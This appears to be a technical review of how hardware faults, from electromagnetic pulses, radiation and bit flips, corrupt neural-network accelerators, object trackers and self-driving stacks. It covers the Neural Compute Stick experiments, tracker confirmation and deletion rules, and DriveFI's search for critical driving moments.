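The two ResNets showed eight small deviations when the pulse came during the run and none when it came before. The researchers interpret this to mean that an earlier pulse can act only through stored data, and that corrupted stored data in a ResNet tends to have either no effect or a devastating one. This would imply that the eight small deviations came from corrupted activations. But the stick processed one image at a time, so a passing error in the activations could change only one answer in 512, or 0.2 percentage points, and a trial needed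 at least six changed answers to count as a small deviation. The eight trials therefore probably involved stored data as well, and they are too few to support much of an explanation.

Because of the 1-point threshold, a trial also counted as unchanged if a pulse spoiled one image but had no lasting effect. When the researchers compared outputs image by image, they found errors that disappeared when the same image ran again, as well as lasting errors that affected only one or two images. They discuss both as small deviations, although most such trials would fall below their threshold. The counts in the table are therefore good evidence about lasting errors, but they don't measure how often a pulse corrupts a single frame.

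VGG-11 had many more small deviations than the ResNets at both timings. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that the wide, fully connected layers at its end reduce the effect of some corrupted values, so many images are still classified correctly. They could not test this because they had no way to locate the corruption within the network.

### Overlapping requests

To save time, many applications queue several images so that the chip receives one while processing another. The researchers tried this with ResNet-50 and 128 images per trial. With a pulse during the run, about 48 percent of trials ended in device failure, compared with about 25 percent when the stick handled one image at a time, but lasting collapses were less common. With a pulse before the run, device failures were rarer than in the one-at-a-time trials, and the great majority of trials showed a small deviation.

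When requests overlapped and the pulse came during the run, hardly any trial kept its normal accuracy. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that one pulse affected several images at different stages of processing. That cannot explain the small deviations after an earlier pulse, when the chip held no images. The short runs may be part of the reason. In a separate comparison of run lengths, no trial counted as unchanged with 64 or 128 images, which the researchers attribute to accuracy changing in coarser steps when there are fewer images. The rise in device failures does not depend on the accuracy threshold, so it is the more reliable finding.

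### What the pulses may have corrupted

A lasting collapse could come from corruption of the weights, the instructions for the vector processors, or settings such as scaling factors and memory addresses. Reloading the network replaces all of these, so the recovery doesn't show which was corrupted. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) aimed pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers, so there is less doubt about what the pulses hit.

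Most of the wrong outputs came from pulses with the coil over one of two spots about 7 mm apart, while pulses in the area between them mainly caused device failures. From this pattern, the researchers suspect that memory and arithmetic units lie towards the sides of the chip and control logic in the middle, but Intel has not published the layout.

The researchers recorded the complete output for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, scores reached the limits of the chip's number format, plus or minus 1,023.5, and the network gave every image the same class. That class differed between collapses, even with the same pulse settings. In the other ten, the scores looked normal, but the network chose among about 350 classes instead of the usual 640 or so, and it agreed with the intact network on about 23 percent of the images.

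The 23 percent agreement suggests that some collapses are milder than an accuracy below 5 percent implies. ResNet-50 normally classifies 78 percent of the images correctly, so if the agreement was spread evenly over the images, the corrupted network would still have classified about 18 percent correctly. The recordings come from different runs from those in the table, since a network can't predict 640 different classes for 512 images.

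Very large values also appeared in an earlier test of the same stick. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues fired bursts of pulses while the stick ran a small handwritten-digit classifier. In some cases, values such as −1.5 in a fully connected layer became values near 2,047. When they repeated the successful settings 100 times, 21 percent of the attempts produced a wrong digit, 32 percent a system error and 47 percent no fault. They did not examine whether the errors lasted into later inferences.

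### Lasting errors under radiation

NASA had already tested the stick with radiation, although Kučerák and colleagues describe the test by Bhasin and colleagues as the only earlier study of the chip's response to faults. Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022), in *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, exposed the stick to heavy ions and protons and found both hangs and persistent wrong classifications. Radiation can therefore cause lasting errors, as electromagnetic pulses do. For a spacecraft in a high orbit or between planets, Casey and colleagues expect heavy ions to cause 0.083 hangs or persistent wrong classifications a day, or about one every 12 days. This rate does not apply to cars, because the atmosphere stops these ions.

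A proton-beam test of another accelerator recorded one of these errors as it began. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, ran a small image classifier in blocks of 100 inferences and reloaded it between blocks. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. Something the chip keeps from one inference to the next had gone wrong after the 61st image, well after loading. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the program, the system log and the power readings all looked normal.

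How long an error lasts also depends on how often a chip reloads its network. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, found that most output errors in that accelerator disappeared at the next inference. They attribute this to the chip probably copying model data from external memory at the start of every inference. Other errors lasted until a full restart. The external memory was outside the beam, so the test provides little evidence about errors in the stored copy, which the chip would reload each time.

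### Watchdogs, reference images and duplicate hardware

Kučerák and colleagues propose three safeguards that need no change to the stick, though they did not measure how many errors each would catch in use. The simplest is a watchdog, a timer on the host that cuts the stick's power and reloads the network if an answer takes too long. In their experiments, it waited five seconds, and power cycling recovered the stick after every device failure they observed. At 30 frames a second, five seconds is 150 frames, so a vehicle would need a much shorter limit to keep control during a hang. A watchdog can't detect a collapse, because the wrong answers arrive on time.

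To detect a collapse, the host can classify a reference image with a known answer every T seconds and reload the network if the answer changes. If the accelerator runs r inferences a second, a fault at a random moment corrupts r · T / 2 outputs on average before the next check, and r · T at worst. With 30 inferences a second and a check every 10 seconds, that is about 150 on average and 300 at worst. The table shows the effect of more frequent checks, again for a car at 33.5 m/s.

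| Time between checks | Corrupted outputs, average | Corrupted outputs, worst case | Distance travelled, worst case | Share of inferences used for checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 150 | 300 | 335 m | 0.3% |
| 1 s | 15 | 30 | 34 m | 3.3% |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 | 3 | 3.4 m | 33% |

Only the shortest interval stays within Saxena's limit of three lost frames, and it uses a third of the accelerator's capacity. Reloading takes additional time, and the stick can't process camera images until the reload is complete.

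These figures also assume that the check catches the error. In the ten milder collapses, the corrupted network still agreed with the intact one on 23 percent of images, so a check with one reference image would miss roughly a quarter of such cases. Repeating the check with the same image wouldn't help, because the corrupted network would normally give the same answer. Using more images would help. If their results were independent, a check with three images would miss the error in 0.23³, or about 1.2 percent, of these cases. The host can also compare all the scores instead of only the top label.

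The choice of images also affects whether a fault is detected. Changes to a network's weights can go undetected with ordinary inputs, so *VerIDeep* (2018), a method for detecting tampering with networks in the cloud, computes test inputs whose outputs are as sensitive as possible to those changes. *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) uses sets of test images to find faults in the arithmetic hardware while a system is running.

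Reference images are poor at detecting small deviations. If an error changes 2 percent of all answers, each reference image has only about a 2 percent chance of revealing it, and even 50 independent images would miss it 36 percent of the time. Reference images also miss errors that affect only one frame. For both kinds of error, Kučerák and colleagues recommend running every image on two accelerators and comparing the answers, or on three and taking a majority vote. This requires extra hardware and adds some delay, and a disturbance that affects all the accelerators in the same way can still go unnoticed. Running each image twice on one stick would avoid the extra hardware, but after a collapse both runs would use the same corrupted network and would normally agree. In *Resilient TensorFlow*, Garrett (2024) found a weakness in the on-chip memory of Google's Edge TPU accelerator that can also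 undermine hardware redundancy.

Another option is to check each output as it arrives. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes a small add-on network that checks for misclassifications caused by corrupted weights, using the relations between classes that the main network has learned. It was over 90 percent accurate in detecting single errors. When it succeeds, it could reduce the delay from seconds to one frame. But at 30 frames a second, a false alarm on only 1 percent of healthy frames would produce one about every three seconds, too often for the host to reload the network each time.

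The host can also reload the network on a schedule. Garrett validated a way of refreshing the weights on the Edge TPU to deal with persistent faults. But reloading may not always be enough. Memon and colleagues could not tell whether reloading had ended their run of false birds, because the next block failed to complete. They recommend reloading after a failed check and, if the refreshed system fails again, taking more drastic steps, up to a power cycle.

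## One wrong frame or many: an object detector and its tracker

Engineers often rely on the tracker to handle errors too brief for a reference image to catch. In *Hardware faults that matter*, a study of bit flips in object detectors, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) expect a tracker to "regularize instantaneous alterations". Whether it does depends on how many frames are wrong and what the tracker has in memory when they arrive.

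### How a tracker adds and drops objects

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic tracker called SORT. Like Autoware's tracker, it corrects each object's predicted position with a matching detection. It finds matches by measuring the overlap between predicted and detected bounding boxes, the rectangles around objects in the image. If a track has no match, SORT keeps moving it at its last estimated velocity. A detection that matches no track starts a new one, which is provisional until further detections confirm it.

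A common rule, given in *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025), confirms a track after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. The first requirement, called probation, filters out brief false detections, and the second removes objects that have left the scene.

These thresholds vary widely between trackers. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses recommended settings of 6 detections to create a track and 60 misses to delete it, which are 0.2 and 2 seconds at 30 frames a second. Bewley and colleagues delete a track after a single missed frame, partly because their constant-velocity model predicts real motion poorly. With that setting, one faulty frame is enough to remove an object, which then returns under a new identity.

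### A gap of one frame and a gap of six

Suppose a tracker confirms an object after three consecutive detections, deletes it after five consecutive misses, and passes only confirmed objects to the planner. If a fault makes the detector miss a confirmed car for one frame, the tracker uses the car's predicted position and keeps passing the car to the planner.

If the fault hides the car for six frames, the tracker deletes the car's track in the fifth. The detector finds the car again in the seventh frame, but the tracker does not confirm the new track until the ninth, so the car is missing from the planner's list in frames five to eight. At 30 frames a second, those four frames last 133 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 33.5 m/s travels 4.5 m.

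More generally, if the tracker confirms at the H-th detection and deletes at the D-th miss, a gap of g frames removes a confirmed object from the list for this long:

- 0 frames, if g is less than D
- g − D + H frames, if g is D or more

In the example, a four-frame gap does not remove the car, but a five-frame gap removes it for three frames. A higher deletion limit avoids this loss, but the tracker then relies on prediction for longer. If the hidden car brakes at 6 m/s², a constant-velocity prediction is about 5 cm wrong after four frames and nearly 12 m wrong after 59.

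The effect of a single missed frame also depends on when it falls:

| When the detector misses one frame | Effect on the planner's list |
|---|---|
| First frame in which the object is visible | Object appears one frame late |
| Second frame | Two frames late |
| Third frame, just before confirmation | Three frames late |
| After confirmation, with no other recent misses | None |
| Just after a van has hidden the object for four frames | Object missing for three frames |

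Other rules give different results. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) confirms a track once it is half a second old and has five detections. As written, the rule does not require the detections to be consecutive. Camera frames are 50 milliseconds apart, so there are about ten in half a second, and one missed detection need not delay confirmation. However, every new object has to wait half a second to be confirmed.

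Some trackers calculate the probability that an object exists rather than count misses. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a car that a detector misses for three frames. The tracker starts with a 99.9 percent probability that the car exists, or odds of 999 to 1. If the detector misses a real object 5 percent of the time and misses are independent, each miss multiplies the odds by 0.05. The probability falls to 98, 71 and then 11 percent.

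A detector that has just missed a car is likely to miss it again in a similar image. When Motro and Ghosh allow for this, the probability that the car is still there after three misses is 87.5 percent. The same reasoning applies to a hardware error that lasts several frames. The misses share one cause, so they are weak evidence that the object has gone.

Closed-loop simulations give some idea of what a longer gap does to a vehicle. In the safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash with a stopped car. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a detector using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, along with a simple tracker and an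 emergency brake. They imitated the effects of deliberate attacks on the lidar rather than hardware faults.

When the car ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision, compared with none without the errors. The exact figures need some caution because the emergency brake acted in 6.1 percent of the error-free runs, even though the lowest recorded time to collision was 1.6 seconds and the brake's threshold was 1.2 seconds, possibly because the perceived and true values differed.

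### A detection in the wrong place

A fault can also move a detection instead of removing it. The simplest position filter corrects its prediction by a fixed fraction of the difference between measurement and prediction, called the gain. With a gain of 0.3:

new estimate = prediction + 0.3 × (measurement − prediction)

If the filter has the correct position of a stationary car and receives one detection that is 10 m off, its estimate is wrong by 3.0 m in that frame. Each correct detection then removes 30 percent of the remaining error, leaving 2.1 m in the next frame and 1.5 m in the one after. The error falls below half a metre after six correct frames.

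A lower gain reduces the peak error but slows the recovery. With a gain of 0.1, the errors are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 m. For any gain between 0 and 1, the errors over all frames add up to 10 m, so the filter spreads the error over time without removing it. If five consecutive detections are 10 m off, a filter with a gain of 0.3 is 8.3 m off after the fifth.

Outlier rejection can keep the wrong measurement out of the track entirely. Wang and colleagues use a gate based on the squared distance between detection and prediction, divided by the tracker's expected variance. If the expected standard deviation is 1 m, a 10 m outlier scores 10² / 1² = 100. A gate that admits 99 percent of correct detections in one dimension has a limit of about 6.6, so the tracker rejects the outlier. It then records one miss for the old track and starts an unconfirmed track from the rejected detection, which it soon deletes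 if no other detection matches.

Smaller errors still pass the gate. A detection 2.5 m off scores 6.25 and moves the estimate by 0.75 m. The gate also widens while an object is undetected, because uncertainty about its position grows. If the standard deviation has reached 4 m, the 10 m outlier scores 6.25 and passes. A Kalman filter, which recalculates its gain at every step, also gives a new detection more weight when its prediction is uncertain. A wrong detection straight after a gap can therefore do more harm than the same detection in the middle of a steady track.

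Most trackers also estimate velocity. Suppose the filter changes the velocity by 0.05 times the position difference, divided by the time between frames. At 30 frames a second, a detection 1 m too far to the left adds a false leftward velocity of 0.05 × 1 × 30 = 1.5 m/s. If correct detections follow, this error falls to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 m/s over the next three frames, then overshoots slightly in the other direction. If no further detection matches the track, the error remains, and a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for two seconds would move the car's estimated position about 3.3 m sideways, almost the width of a lane, before deleting the track.

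A false velocity can carry a track away from the real object, so that later correct detections fail to match it. Jia and colleagues used this effect in an attack, altering images so that the detector replaced the car's real box with one shifted slightly to the side. The shifted box matched the existing track and gave it a false velocity. When the detector worked again, the real car no longer matched the track, so the tracker treated the car as a new object. With the recommended settings, the false track could last two seconds, while the real car was missing for 0.2 seconds.

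On 20 video clips, the attack needed two to three wrong frames on average and sometimes only one. With three wrong frames it succeeded almost every time, whereas attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. These rates don't apply to hardware faults, because the attackers chose a shift small enough to match the track in the wrong frame and large enough to prevent a match later. A random bit flip would produce such a shift only by chance.

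### Bit flips and stuck bits in three detectors

In the 2022 study, Qutub and colleagues examined how often a hardware fault changes the detections at all. They tested three detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on images from the general dataset COCO and the driving datasets KITTI and Lyft, though not in every combination. For transient faults, they used 1,000 images per dataset and injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into activations and weights separately, removing each flip after one image.

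Average precision, the usual score for detectors, pools the objects from all images. One image with hundreds of false objects can therefore affect it as much as hundreds of images with one false object each. Qutub and colleagues instead measured the share of images in which a fault changed the number of false or missed objects without producing infinity or NaN. They counted images with infinity or NaN separately, because software can detect these values.

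The two measures can disagree strongly. Faults in the weights reduced the average precision of YOLOv3 on KITTI from 89.4 to 34.4 percent, although only 3.2 percent of images were corrupted in an example with the same detector and dataset. For Faster R-CNN, average precision changed by less than 1 percentage point, even though corrupted images lost between 10 and 33 percent of their correct detections on average.

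Across all combinations, bit flips in activations silently corrupted 0.4 to 1.8 percent of images, and bit flips in weights corrupted 1.5 to 4.2 percent. In corrupted COCO images, an activation fault in YOLOv3 added an average of 333 false objects and removed 42 percent of the correct ones. The image-level measure suits a system that acts on every frame, but it counts any change, including one that corrects a mistake.

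Qutub and colleagues tested whether errors would persist by running YOLOv3 on one Lyft video of 126 frames, about four seconds long. They injected 1,000 stuck bits into activations and 1,000 into weights, one at a time. To save time, they used only exponent bits stuck at 1, then scaled the results to all 32 bits. They counted a pixel as persistently wrong if false boxes covered it in at least 10 of the last 15 frames, with some allowance for movement. Fifteen frames last half a second, which they estimated to be the critical time for reacting to a false object. They applied a similar rule to missing objects.

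A stuck bit produced persistent false objects in 1.8 percent of cases when it was in an activation and in 3 percent when it was in a weight. Persistent missing objects were much rarer. When the highest exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, the chance of a persistent false region was 96 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the 3 percent average over a weight's 32 bits. These regions covered more than four-fifths of the image on average.

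The results for weights also apply to persistent errors from transient faults, because a weight bit stuck at 1 has the same effect as one that flipped from 0 to 1.

The pixel rule is a rough substitute for a tracker. It has no object identities, velocity filter or fusion with other sensors, and no planner acts on the result. It can count a pixel as persistently wrong when a different false box covers it in each frame, although a real tracker might never confirm any of those boxes. It can also exaggerate missing objects. A detector that repeatedly misses a car for two frames and finds it in the third misses it in 10 of 15 frames, yet a tracker that deletes an object after five consecutive misses would keep a confirmed car throughout. But under the rule of three consecutive detections, the same pattern would prevent a new car from being confirmed.

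### How accurate each frame has to be

A system can also combine frames by voting. Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues, in *Functional Criticality Analysis of Structural Faults in AI Accelerators*, a study from Duke University and Intel, calculate the lowest accuracy per frame that an autonomous system could tolerate. The system classifies an object in K frames and accepts a class if at least D percent of the frames agree. If each frame is right with probability P, the probability of a correct decision is:

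P_M = Σ C(K, i) · Pⁱ · (1 − P)^(K − i), for i from m to K

Here m is D percent of K, rounded up, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose which i frames are right. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted the result for 70 and 150 frames, each with thresholds of 50 and 70 percent. All four curves level off when P is around 0.8, so the researchers set 80 percent as the minimum accuracy per frame and called faults that push accuracy below it "catastrophically critical".

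With a threshold of 70 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent, the formula predicts a correct decision about 99.9 percent of the time for 150 frames and 98 percent for 70. At 30 frames a second, a camera would take five seconds to collect 150 frames, and using only one second of frames lowers the figure to 94 percent.

The formula also holds only if errors in different frames are independent, but Chaudhuri and colleagues study permanent stuck-at faults, which can cause the same mistake every time. Suppose a fault makes a classifier fail on every image of two classes out of ten and never on the other eight. Its average accuracy is 80 percent if the classes are equally common, but the vote is always wrong for objects in those two classes, however many frames it includes. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the faults on handwritten digits without a tracker, so the 80 percent limit comes from the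 formula and not from an experiment with a vehicle.

### Computing faults in a real tracker

Tracking removes transient missed detections if the tracker has already confirmed the object and the run of wrong frames, including any misses just before it, stays below the deletion limit. If the fault moves a detection, the tracker also has to reject it or absorb a small shift, and the next correct detection has to match the existing track. For tracking to remove a false object, the false detections have to stop before the tracker confirms it.

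Once the tracker confirms a false object, the same memory prolongs the error. In the tracker that needs three detections to confirm an object and deletes it after five misses, two false detections don't change the planner's list, but three put a false object on it for five frames. With the settings Jia and colleagues used, six consecutive false detections, which last 0.2 seconds, put a false object on the list for two seconds.

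In the most direct experiment, *ERODE*, Valpreda, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) flipped bits in the activations of a detector on street videos and passed its output through a tracker based on SORT, which also filled in missing objects. With faults in every second frame, the detector alone lost about 40 percent of its precision at the middle of three fault rates and 70 percent at the highest. Tracking greatly reduced the loss of both precision and recall, the share of real objects found. Valpreda and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to objects that stayed in memory after leaving the image, and to real objects that the confirmation rule filtered out because the detector found them inconsistently.

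The test favoured the tracker because faults hit every second, third, fourth or fifth frame and never two in a row. But it was also severe, because even the lowest fault rate, with faults in every second frame, involved more than 11 million bit flips over the whole dataset. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of one isolated particle strike or a long run of wrong frames.

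Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (*BRAUM*, 2022) injected errors into many parts of Autoware, including its camera and lidar trackers. No error from the perception modules reached the vehicle's commands. The researchers attribute this to the combination of camera and lidar data, not to the trackers' memory. In the DriveFI experiments, Jha and colleagues found that only 2 percent of misclassifications lasted more than one frame, and sensor fusion again helped to mask them.

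Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how a real tracker responds to computing faults. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a closed-loop test bench that flips bits in the processors of a driving system, but it focuses on generating tests for the whole system. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) deliberately separates the detector from the robot's movement, so errors can't reach the motors. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests the perception of Baidu's Apollo driving system in simulation and on a real vehicle, but with faults in the sensors, not the computer.

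Attack simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues suggest that a short confirmation period may not be enough. False obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs, and the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds in 72.6 percent of those cases. A controller that waited 0.3 seconds before braking would avoid most of these false alarms, but at 33.5 m/s the car would travel another 10 m towards a real obstacle before it began to brake.

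## The moment in the drive: DriveFI on two self-driving systems

A car that starts braking 10 m late needs 10 m of spare room, and the room available changes from second to second. Jha and colleagues built DriveFI to find the moments when there is too little. They injected faults into two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, first at random and then at moments chosen with a statistical model. None of the random single faults caused a hazard, but 82 percent of those injected at the chosen moments did.

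The idea of choosing when to inject a fault was about a year old when DriveFI appeared. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes sensor faults in openpilot that start when the driving situation makes a particular command unsafe. These faults covered more hazard scenarios than random faults did. Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Kayotee*, used a similar injection tool on NVIDIA's software but withheld the numbers for proprietary reasons. DriveFI applied the idea to industrial software, automated the choice of fault and moment, and came with published results.

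### The room left to stop

DriveFI measures spare room as the safety potential:

safety potential = distance available − distance needed to stop

The safety potential is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop at the strongest deceleration that is still comfortable. The car counts as safe while the potential is above zero, both along the road and sideways. Lane edges count as obstacles, so drifting out of the lane is also unsafe.

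On a straight road, a car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*² / (2*a*). DriveFI calculates stops on a curve numerically, holding the steering angle fixed and ignoring skidding, slopes and weather. Jha and colleagues don't give their value of *a*. The *Kayotee* paper cites a braking distance of at least 64 m from 24.6 m/s (55 mph), which corresponds to 4.7 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 33.5 m/s needs 119 m to stop.

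In the main example, all the cars on a highway are travelling at 33.5 m/s, and the driving system processes 30 frames a second. The self-driving car is accelerating gently, with a safety potential of 20 m, when a human driver starts to change lanes in front of it, which reduces the potential to 2 m. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the potential falls below zero, and braking can no longer prevent a crash.

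Suppose the extra throttle adds 2 m/s² of acceleration and the other car keeps its speed. With 2 m to spare, the error uses up the potential in 0.14 seconds, or about four frames. Before the lane change, with 20 m to spare, the same error would have taken 1.25 seconds, or 37 frames. The lane change therefore cut the time the car could tolerate the error by a factor of nine, although nothing in the computer had changed. On these figures, an error lasting a single frame would not have used up the potential even at the worst moment.

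Jha and colleagues compare the example with a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. After the car ahead changed lanes, Autopilot accelerated towards the speed limit and recognized a second vehicle further ahead too late. A design problem caused that crash, but a hardware fault that delayed perception at the same moment could have had the same result.

### Random faults in DriveAV

Jha and colleagues injected the random processor faults while DriveAV drove three simulated highway scenarios with two cameras and a lidar. Each scenario has 500 frames, or 67 seconds at 7.5 frames a second. For reference, they first ran each scenario 50 times without faults. They could not repeat the processor test on Apollo, because Apollo and the injection tool needed different versions of NVIDIA's driver software.

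In the 2,400 runs, 1.9 percent of faults changed the throttle, brake or steering, 7.35 percent crashed or hung the software, and none caused a hazard. In the scenario the paper shows in detail, the median closest distance to an obstacle was 16 m without faults, and the car came about as close with faults.

This is partly because each new frame produces a new result. Jha and colleagues put the rate of production systems at 60 to 100 inferences a second, so a new result replaces a wrong one after 10 to 17 milliseconds. The system also combines camera and lidar data, which gives it a second source of data on each object, and none of the misclassifications changed a command. A wrong command that gets past fusion and the controller's smoothing still does no harm if the road is clear.

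Tian and colleagues searched for combinations of camera and lidar faults that make Apollo's sensor fusion fail, and found some that led to safety violations. Such faults can distort the data for much longer than a single wrong instruction would.

The misclassification rate of 0.02 percent is too low to be a share of runs. It makes more sense as a share of frames, though the paper does not confirm this. The runs contained 2,400 × 500 = 1.2 million frames, so 0.02 percent would be 240 misclassifications. The 2 percent of these that lasted more than one frame would then be about five cases. One of them lasted eight frames, during which a car at 33.5 m/s travels 36 m.

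It is also uncertain how closely DriveFI's random one- and two-bit flips resemble real errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated gate-level faults in a graphics processor and found that fewer than 40 percent of bit-flip corruptions changed only one bit. Low bits flipped more often than high ones, and many other faults nullified the value. More flipped bits tend to make an error larger, but a preference for low bits makes it smaller, so DriveFI's flips could have been too mild or too severe.

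The processor test covered only the graphics processor. A controller's short calculations usually run on the ordinary processor (CPU), so the test probably missed errors that start there.

### Ten to a hundred wrong frames

To test longer errors, Jha and colleagues overwrote the outputs of software modules in both driving systems. They defined 41 fault types, each pairing one output with one wrong value, such as full throttle, zero braking, a missing lane marking or an obstacle that disappears. For speeds and positions, which have no fixed maximum, they used double or half the true value, because the system might have recognized anything more extreme as an error.

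No random single-frame error of this kind caused a hazard. The researchers then corrupted between 10 and 100 consecutive frames, which is 1.3 to 13.3 seconds at 7.5 frames a second. When they chose the outputs and wrong values at random, the cars still stayed out of danger, though by a smaller margin:

| | Closest obstacle, no fault | Closest obstacle, 10–100 wrong frames | Furthest from lane centre, no fault | Furthest from lane centre, 10–100 wrong frames |
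|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, one city scenario | 8.7 m | 8.0 m | 0.34 m | 0.70 m |
| DriveAV, one highway scenario | 15.2 m | 12.6 m | 0.024 m | 0.43 m |

A car counted as leaving its lane at 0.80 m from the centre, so Apollo came within 10 cm of a hazard.

Holding one output at a fixed wrong value for many frames did cause a few hazards. Random values presumably push the car in different directions and partly cancel out, while a throttle stuck at its maximum always pushes it the same way.

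To compare modules, Jha and colleagues counted the runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any fault-free run. For Apollo, this happened in 46 percent of runs with a wrong steering angle, 43 percent with a wrong lane type, 10 percent with a wrong obstacle class and 7 percent with a wrong throttle value. The throttle figure may partly reflect normal variation between runs, because with 50 fault-free runs for comparison, one more would have up to a 4 percent chance of setting a new extreme on at least one of the two measures.

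DriveAV handled missing lanes and obstacles much better than Apollo 3.0. It has a separate network that detects free road surface, so it can avoid an object that the detector has lost or misclassified. Apollo 3.0 had no such network.

A driving system can also correct an error after it has affected the car. In one DriveAV run, the throttle was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, or four seconds, and the car sped up. Jha and colleagues compared the running total of the system's brake commands with the total in a fault-free run. The difference grew until frame 232 and then stayed level, so the system braked harder until it had undone the error, then drove normally.

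Braking restores the speed but doesn't give back the distance. Suppose a false throttle command adds 2 m/s² and overrides the brakes while it lasts, after which the car brakes at 4.7 m/s² until it has lost the extra speed. With T as the length of the error, the car ends up further forward than it should be by:

½ · 2 · T² · (1 + 2 / 4.7)

| Wrong frames | Duration | Extra speed | Extra distance |
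|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 s | 0.3 m/s | 0.03 m |
| 10 | 1.3 s | 2.7 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 20 | 2.7 s | 5.3 m/s | 10 m |
| 30 | 4.0 s | 8.0 m/s | 23 m |

The distance grows with the square of the error's duration, so three times as many wrong frames take up nine times the distance. Whether the car has 23 m to spare depends on when the error starts.

In another run with 30 wrong throttle frames, the error began at frame 400. The car had too little time to stop and was already in an unsafe state when the error ended. The two runs suggest that the same error can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at another, but they may not be comparable, because the paper plots the second run among the Apollo results while the text that follows seems to describe it as a DriveAV run. The paper also reports that "only 20" throttle faults led to unsafe states in Apollo, which probably means 20 consecutive frames.

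### How the Bayesian network predicts the next frame

Jha and colleagues considered a single fault more likely in practice than a long series, so they looked for moments when one wrong frame would be enough. Each Apollo scenario has 2,400 frames, so 41 fault types give 98,400 possible single faults. Simulating all of them at nine minutes each would take 615 days per scenario. DriveFI therefore uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence one another, to predict which faults are worth simulating.

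The network has a node for each important variable, such as the car's speed, the planner's requested throttle and the throttle command after smoothing. Arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, and further arrows connect each frame to the next across three successive frames. The model treats each variable as a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus normally distributed noise. Jha and colleagues fitted the weights to fault-free runs, and added runs with random faults because some variables hardly change in normal driving.

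The search then works as follows:

1. Drive the scenario once without faults and record every variable in every frame.
2. Pick a frame with a positive safety potential and one of the 41 fault types, such as full throttle.
3. Set the corrupted variable to its wrong value and cut the arrows that lead into it. In normal driving, full throttle is a sign of a clear road, but a fault can cause it in any traffic. Cutting the arrows stops the network from treating the wrong value as evidence about the road.
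4. Keep the recorded values of all variables that the fault cannot affect, and calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next frame.
5. Use the equations of motion to find the car's new position and its new stopping distance.
6. If the predicted safety potential is zero or less, add the fault to the list of critical faults.

Suppose a car is 17.0 m from a pedestrian and travelling at 12 m/s. Braking at 4.7 m/s², it needs 15.3 m to stop, which leaves a potential of 1.7 m. In the recorded run, the car brakes at 4 m/s². The fault would instead make it accelerate at 3 m/s² for one 0.133-second frame.

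| Next frame | Recorded run | With throttle error |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 11.5 m/s | 12.4 m/s |
| Distance to pedestrian | 15.4 m | 15.4 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 14.0 m | 16.4 m |
| Safety potential | 1.4 m | −1.0 m |

The distance to the pedestrian is almost the same in both cases. The fault is critical because the car now moves faster and needs more room to stop.

A negative potential doesn't make a crash certain, because the calculation assumes comfortable braking and most cars can brake harder. The network also predicts only one frame ahead and uses the same weights throughout the drive, and its weighted sums can't exactly reproduce a rule such as "delete the track after five misses". DriveFI therefore simulates every fault on the list to check whether it causes a hazard.

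### Sixty-eight critical scenes

Across the three Apollo scenarios, the network listed 561 critical faults, and 460 of them caused a hazard in the simulator. All 561 fell in 68 of the 7,200 frames, and the paper calls those 68 frames critical scenes. At 7.5 frames a second, they make up about nine seconds of the 16 minutes of driving.

One scenario had no critical scenes because the other vehicles were in a different lane, and one wrong frame was not enough to push the car into that lane. The second scenario had 21 critical scenes and the third had 47.

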